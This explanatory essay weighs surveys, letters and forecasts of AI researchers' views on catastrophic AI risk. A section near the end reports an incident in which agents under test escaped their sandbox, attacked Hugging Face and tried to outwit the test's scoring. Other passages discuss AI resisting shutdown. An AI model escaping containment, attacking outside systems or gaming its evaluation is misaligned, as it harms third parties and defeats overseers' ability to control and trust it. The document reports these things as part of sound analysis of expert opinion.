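AI researchers have given their views on catastrophe in joint warning letters, official reviews and surveys. People tend to quote the three interchangeably, although a letter shows only who was willing to sign a particular text. A survey can show what the many researchers who never sign letters think, if enough of them reply and the question is clear. The survey results are less alarming than the letters, but not reassuring.

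### Joint warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, invited AI experts and public figures to sign the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei signed it. The organisers kept it short because they thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

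The short text attracted signatures, but readers can learn little from it about what the signatories believe. It contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it, since even that is a good reason for a global effort, and so could someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Because the text is about priorities, it also combines a belief about the size of the risk with a view about what governments should do.

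In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a far more specific statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and control it, and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside public figures as different as Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but Altman and Amodei did not. The signatories made a scientific consensus on safety a condition for building the technology, whereas critics of GM crops had denied that such a consensus existed.

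In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Hinton, Bengio and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, a sudden acceleration in AI progress. The paper is more useful than the letters for understanding why these people are worried, because it contains an argument that other researchers can examine and reject.

A list of signatures shows who signed but not how many colleagues read the text and declined. Interviews have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit group that shares many of the signatories' worries, filmed 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of the interviews. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google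 DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some of them clearly do believe this, but twelve interviews are too few to show what share of them do.

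### The official reviews

The nearest equivalent to the National Academies' review of GM crops is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. It concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities this would take but were getting better at some of them, such as working without supervision. It also reported that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

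The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had little besides expert opinion to draw on for the probability of catastrophe, and its references include a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Someone who cites the report and the survey as separate evidence that experts are worried, or that they are split, is therefore partly counting the same opinions twice.

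### What researchers told AI Impacts

Katja Grace led AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers critics of the method. She explains that the team tried to avoid attracting only worried researchers by describing the subject in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and by paying respondents $50.

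One question asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question in a study of the audience at a Harvard event. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

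The other respondents got one of two variants at random. The first asked only about catastrophe caused by human inability to control future AI systems, and the second asked about catastrophe within the next 100 years. The median for the 100-year question was also 5 per cent, but the median for loss of control was 10 per cent. These answers cannot all be right, because catastrophe through loss of control cannot be more probable than catastrophe from any cause. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause apparently made respondents think catastrophe more likely.

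AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The notice of the results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the researchers' outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's figures. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10 per cent. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was now 10 per cent, which SMARTmania also reports, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When the team combined the three variants of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

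The median doubled in a little over a year, but researchers' opinions probably moved less than that suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so if many answers are 5 per cent and many are 10, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the next survey, that year moved to 2042. But when the team asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording and definitions. The survey team is not sure why the gap is so large.

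### What worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report on a University College London survey that they describe as the largest of AI researchers so far. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024 they invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers in an online repository, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. Three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

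The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. No worry dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). Existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came to 3.4 per cent, less than the 5.1 per cent for hype.

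The figure for existential risk may understate concern about catastrophe, because the team put some related answers under other headings. These were alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and disempowerment, meaning that people lose agency or meaning as machines take over (1.0 per cent). With existential risk they add up to 10.4 per cent, but some answers may have received more than one code. An answer about uncontrollable machines killing everyone, for example, could count under both existential risk and alignment. The share of answers with at least one of the four codes is therefore between 4.0 per cent, the size of the largest code, and 10.4 per cent. The codes also include answers that are not about catastrophe. One respondent under advanced AI called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, "the most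 interesting one".

A separate code for unspecified safety fears accounts for 1.6 per cent and includes an answer warning that AGI is coming before anyone is ready. Adding it raises the upper limit to 12 per cent, which still leaves about seven in eight researchers who named something else as their main worry.

Researchers who think AGI is inevitable, about half the sample, were more likely than the rest to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These answers do not support the assumption, common outside the field, that anyone who expects very powerful AI must want to stop it.

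### Two outlooks

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why experts' estimates differ so much. He contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, saying how far they agreed with nine statements.

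People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that users can always switch off a misbehaving system. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Each is a cluster of opinions that tended to go together, but he linked opinions whose correlation was as low as 0.25, so many respondents held a mixture of both.

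People with the two outlooks also differed in what they had read. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned, and Field concludes that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts.

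His data fit the opposite explanation equally well, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who find the danger far-fetched. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts, so each group could accuse the other of ignorance. The sample is also weak because it included only about ten safety researchers, the group that differs most from the rest, and most of them came through a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was affiliated with.

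A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), set a much lower threshold for catastrophe: more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A bad enough cyberattack would qualify without threatening humanity. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others reasoned, and revise their answers over several rounds. They judged that 18 of the risks have a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carry on as usual. The panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists, so its answers do not show what AI researchers alone believe.

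IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel members' choices were scattered when they named their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power and by disinformation.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | October 2023 | 2,778 authors (15% of those invited) | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% in one wording |
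| AI Impacts, 2024 round, as told by Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 authors (10% replied) | The same | Median 10% on the general wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors (4% of those invited) | The one thing that worries you most | 3.4% existential risk |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 experts (10%) | Agreement with nine statements | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% say the risks are overstated |
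| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Probability of, for example, a million deaths by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Cybernews poll, as told by Playtech | October 2026 | 103 authors | Is a major risk to humanity from self-improving AI plausible within five years? | About 64% very or somewhat plausible |

### How 10 per cent and 3 per cent can both be true

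Campaigners quote the AI Impacts median, and sceptics quote the 3 per cent from London. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because AI Impacts asked how probable an outcome is, while the London team asked people to choose their single greatest worry. A researcher may think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys or permanently subjugates humanity at some unknown date, but also think that fake videos are already swaying elections, and she may well name the videos if she can choose only one worry.

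The researchers AI Impacts questioned in 2024 gave both kinds of answer. About half put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. According to Portfolio, the same survey asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years. For AI making it easier to spread false information, 83 per cent said substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and only 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The two kinds of answer therefore reflect how researchers think, rather than which researchers each team happened to reach.

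The answers are compatible but still odd. A 10 per cent chance of losing everyone would outweigh almost any other harm, so someone who had worked out the implications might be expected to worry about extinction first. Some researchers may care more about harms they can see and do something about. Others may not be confident in the 10 per cent figure, and may use it to mean "not negligible" when they have to give a number. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts reply to critics that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction rather than other terrible outcomes. She adds that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about other issues.

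The London respondents were also more favourable to AI than a median estimate of a 5 or 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might suggest. Of the 4,260 researchers, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater, a far more positive view than the British public's. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. For these scientists, a substantial chance of disaster is a reason for care but not necessarily a reason to stop.

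### The dispute over the wording

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some depend on the assumption that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully before they answered.

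The point about assumptions is fair for some questions, but not for the three about extinction or disempowerment, which refer only to future AI advances or systems. The survey also covered other dangers, and half the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before it mentioned extinction even as an example.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objects that it asks people to speculate about extinction without naming a mechanism, and thinks this distracts from more urgent problems. Specifying a mechanism would make the question clearer, but it can also raise people's estimates, as the variant about loss of control showed. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts did not invite people from the main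 conferences on AI and ethics. She suspects that busy senior researchers ignore such invitations, as she did, and that the survey therefore overrepresents junior people and those eager to be heard.

Other critics are suspicious because AI Impacts has received funds from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has come to see AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that the team has little reason to please anyone because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. Her answer is reasonable but hard for an outsider to check. The wording of the questions is better evidence of whether the survey is biased, because anyone can read it.

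Self-selection can greatly distort results. The audience at the Harvard event answered almost the same question as the researchers, before hearing any of the discussion, and its median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. Grace's main defence against a similar distortion is a check within her own data. She looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 per cent, so AI safety enthusiasts cannot have produced the headline figure. But because people who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same figure as everyone else, it is harder to treat that figure as a considered expert estimate.

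Other biases push the results in different directions. Women replied to the 2023 survey at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

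The form in which people give a probability may matter more than any of this. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers made the same error. She argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5, and many respondents gave far more than 5. She also knows of only one experiment that has found such a large effect. Her argument makes it unlikely that every answer of 5 per cent stands for a tiny probability, but only repeating the experiment with AI researchers could settle how many do.

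O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that AI Impacts treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future, and that asking for a probability conceals both the variety of opinion in the field and each person's uncertainty. They prefer to ask what concerns people and let them choose the terms. Their point about individual uncertainty is stronger than their point about variety. A single number does hide how unsure a person is, but AI Impacts published the wide spread of answers as well as the median. The London question, however, doesn't measure how likely respondents think their main worry is.

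Grace criticises the London survey for its 4 per cent response rate and for excluding 20 per cent of the completed forms. The London team reports a rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses it analysed do come from about 4 per cent of the people it invited. Her complaint about exclusions is weaker, because the team explained that it used only completed forms on which the respondent had ticked a consent box. Only a small minority of the people invited to either survey responded, so neither is a reliable guide to what the rest think.

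Grace treats the answers as rough estimates and describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable. She argues that the numbers are worth collecting because people used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. If that were true, it would be a good reason for the public to relax, but the survey shows that it is false. The 2023 answers can support that modest conclusion even if every individual estimate is badly wrong.

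### What the surveys missed

AI Impacts, the London team, Field and the Delphi panel all finished their fieldwork before the summer of 2026. That July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, the agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, an investigation by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to find out how the test would score them and to outwit it.

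The attack may have changed some researchers' minds. It is evidence that AI systems can cause harm while pursuing a goal that nobody gave them in that form, which is a premise of many arguments about loss of control. The attack is also consistent with LeCun's view that engineers failed to build a secure test.

The Cybernews poll is the only one of these surveys from after the attack, and it is a poor measure of change. It was small, it had no earlier round to compare with, and a trade publication organised it. Even a random sample of that size could easily give results ten percentage points too high or too low. Playtech reports that only 7.8 per cent of respondents found it not at all plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most respondents, however, still saw the greatest dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, much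 as the London researchers had two years earlier.

The surveys probably also miss many of the people closest to the most advanced systems. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and its team thinks staff at frontier AI companies are underrepresented because those companies have been publishing less in the places it searches. Many of the people who gave the starkest warnings in September work at those companies. The surveys therefore cannot show whether the typical employee of a frontier company is as worried as Coxon claimed. The London team found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, but it counted every kind of company that does AI research, not only frontier companies.

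### Where the word "consensus" fits

AI researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is likely or the risk is negligible, so a newspaper is wrong to report either position as the view of "the scientists". In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, almost half of respondents put the chance below 10 per cent. Among well-known researchers, estimates run from LeCun's near zero to Yampolskiy's near certainty.

AI researchers come closest to agreement on the claim that the risk deserves serious work. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more or much more research on AI safety. But 43 per cent of Field's respondents said that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of his sample must have agreed with both statements.

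Researchers do not agree on what anyone should do. AI Impacts asked them which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. The Cybernews respondents leaned further towards slowing or stopping, but they were few, and they answered after a month of headlines about extinction.

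Most of these surveys also did not work like the committees that cleared GM food. The Delphi panel came closest, since its members saw each other's reasons before they settled on an answer, but they still named many different risks as their top concerns.

Experiments can test some of the questions that divide researchers. In Field's survey, 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51 per cent agreed that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Biologists who disagreed about recombinant DNA in the 1970s learned a good deal by feeding altered bacteria to mice, and AI researchers can test whether today's systems resist being switched off. Their results would be less conclusive, because the biologists could test the strain they worried about, while the AI system that people fear most does not yet exist.

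## How much weight a scientific warning or reassurance deserves

Some of the most honoured people in AI research warn of catastrophe, although their field as a whole is divided. This is awkward for people who used to tell opponents of GM food to listen to the scientists, because their critics can ask why they aren't listening now. The challenge is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People without the relevant training should defer to scientists on the safety of GM food.
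2. Many leading scientists warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.
3. So people without the relevant training should defer to those scientists on AI.

A columnist who mocks GM sceptics for ignoring science and then dismisses Hinton looks inconsistent, and so does a campaigner who quotes Hinton but rejects the National Academies' review of GM crops. But deference to scientists on GM food supports deference to their warnings about AI only if whatever justified it in the first case is also present in the second. Whether it is depends on why a layperson should believe scientists in the first place.

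### Reasons to believe an expert

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot follow the technical arguments could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He proposed five kinds of evidence. The novice can watch the experts argue and notice who answers objections. She can find out how many other experts take each side, and what qualified judges think of each expert, as shown by degrees and prizes. She can look for interests that might bias them, and she can check how often each has been right before. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. For example, people who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted.

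The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that no single method makes scientists reliable. Scientific fields earn trust by studying the world over a long period and having their members criticise each other's claims. They do this better when their members differ in background and outlook, because similar colleagues tend to miss the assumptions they share. On this view, even a brilliant scientist's opinion still has to go through that process.

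The premise about GM food meets both standards well. A layperson who accepts the conclusion of the National Academies and similar panels is relying on open criticism among varied specialists, not on anyone's fame. She needs to defer only on the narrow claim that the panels examined.

Many leading scientists have warned about AI risk, and Hinton's and Bengio's credentials are about as strong as any in the field. But this doesn't show that competent scientists as a group reached that view after weighing the evidence. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, accepts that people can generally trust an expert consensus but points out that AI researchers don't have one. LeCun disagrees with Hinton, so anyone who defers to Hinton needs a reason to trust his judgment over LeCun's.

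Most AI researchers think the risk deserves serious work, so Hanania goes too far when he says that the field can't agree on anything. Someone who defers to the scientific consensus on GM crops should, to be consistent, also defer to AI researchers on this point, and accept that they have not settled how likely catastrophe is.

### Tested products and untested systems

When toxicologists call an approved GM soybean as safe as an ordinary one, other people can check that by testing the soybean. If the toxicologists were badly wrong about its effect on a common illness, the mistake would probably have shown up after decades of people eating it. People who warn of AI catastrophe are mostly talking about systems more capable than any that exist now, so they have to infer how those systems would behave from the ones they can test.

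A warning can have value even if the harm has never occurred. Berg and his colleagues had no example of the harm they feared when they asked for a moratorium in 1974, and their request was reasonable even though later experiments were reassuring. Nobody can expect a warning of human extinction to cite a past case. But an untested claim deserves less confidence than a tested one, whether it is a warning or a reassurance. GM assessors already work this way, since they don't assume a new crop is safe because earlier ones were. LeCun's estimate that the risk from AI is nearly zero is also untested, because it concerns machines that nobody has built.

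Goldman's test of track records also applies to people who offer reassurance. In October 2026 Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accused Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, of having doubted at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models, from 2019 onwards, that AI would become much more intelligent. Alexander is a party to a heated quarrel, so his summary of Pinker's views is not neutral. Still, if someone has repeatedly predicted that the next advance wouldn't come and been wrong each time, a novice may reasonably discount his next prediction.

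Forecasters can make claims about AI somewhat more testable by predicting smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting accountable by requiring a precise outcome and a deadline, then waiting. This method can't test predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them. But losses of money or of a thousand lives can be observed, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, both experts and practised forecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harm by 2050. If they are right, they will have earned some credibility on larger harms, though a bad accident is very different from extinction.

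### Skill in building and skill in forecasting

Hinton earned his reputation by working out how to make neural networks learn, which helps him judge what the next models may be able to do. But whether some later system would escape human control, and whether it could then kill everyone, also depends on biology, military defences, and how governments and companies behave. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports a complaint by Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. A virologist would know more about pandemics but probably less about what AI will be able to do in ten years. Hinton is cautious about his own estimate. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's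 how AI could kill us all*.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared people who know the subject with people who are good at forecasting. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats. The rest were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate at predicting events in politics and economics, usually no more than two years ahead. Participants made their own forecasts, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised. Since nobody can wait until 2100 to award a prize, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates:

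| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The less worried participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. The more worried participants replied that an advanced AI system might attack first to avoid being switched off, and might need to succeed only once.

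Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been sifting the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions too distant for the answers ever to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find the near-term questions that would do most to change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

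The disagreement mattered less when participants had to set priorities. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among threats to humanity. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats.

By late 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual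 results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar ranking for the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast rapid progress in 2025 and admits that he was still too cautious. He notes that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally.

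AI experts have the better record on AI progress, which is a reason to prefer their forecasts of what the technology will be able to do, but not yet their forecasts of extinction. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and participants who did well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about long-run catastrophe than those who did badly. Goldman's most promising test therefore doesn't favor either side on extinction.

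Different expectations about the pace of AI progress explain only a small part of the gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of extinction risk. The two groups mostly disagree about what would happen once AI could replace human labour cheaply. When the organisers later asked participants to suppose that such AI had arrived by 2070, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent.

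### Whether the estimates rest on anything

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, made a more radical objection in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that neither experts nor superforecasters have special knowledge that makes their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's. In September 2026 they reposted the essay with a new preface as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider today's estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024, though they do not accuse forecasters of wanting to mislead.

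Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a reliable theory and personal judgement. Insurers use past cases, such as the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers have a reliable theory of asteroid impacts. They can work out how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have counted, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI and the people who govern it. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. After months of argument in the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts still put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or less.

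A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either, because scoring hardly detects people who exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second scores only slightly worse, and only on events with a true probability under 1 per cent. If they forecast different sets of events, each would need a huge number of forecasts before the better one was 95 per cent likely to come out ahead. Under two common scoring rules, the logarithmic rule and the Brier score, the numbers are about a hundred million and about a trillion. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about a hundred thousand under the logarithmic rule, which is still far more than any person answers.

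The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure how small a tiny risk is therefore does better to name a figure at the high end of her range.

The most dismissive reply came from Doom Debates, a podcast devoted to AI risk. Its episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay a misunderstanding of Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, so that anyone can have one about an event that has never occurred. That account of probability is correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept it. They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of such a belief when nobody can show others a good reason to share it.

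A reader of the essay made a better objection, that uncertainty supports an estimate near zero no more than it supports a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Grossi (2025) goes further and argues that a person with no reason to favour one outcome over another should assign doom a higher probability than might first seem right. He also thinks that any estimate is subject to uncertainty about which possibilities to include.

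Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay that if people are going to rely on either group, it should be the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that subject experts were worse at predicting. The tournament's results, which came later, do not support that for AI progress.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". Newer figures are no closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), a panel of experts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2 per cent, while four leading AI models gave a median of 6 per cent and ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The same announcement misreports Amodei's 25 per cent chance of things going very badly as an estimate of human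 extinction, a mistake newspapers also make.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that "10 per cent" is not a measurement, and a layperson should probably treat it as a sign that an informed person is seriously worried. One reader of Hanania's essay thought such a sign would be enough, since a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same response. That holds if the true chance lies in that range, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry that it could be hundreds of times lower.

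### When fifty experts count as two

A letter with hundreds of signatures looks like hundreds of pieces of evidence. How much it is worth depends on whether the signatories tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n experts each estimate some quantity, and each errs a little. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, they partly cancel, and the average of the n estimates has a variance (the usual measure of scatter) n times smaller than a single estimate has. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, less cancels. Let r be the average correlation between the experts' opinions, where 0 means that the opinions are unrelated and 1 means that they move in perfect step. The variance of the average then shrinks only by a factor of

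n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

and this is the number of independent opinions that the n opinions are worth.

In a hypothetical case with 50 experts and r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the experts count as 50 / 25.5 = 1.96, or about two. Recruiting more barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r. Even 5,000 experts with the same correlation would count as about two. If r were only 0.1, the original 50 would count as between eight and nine.

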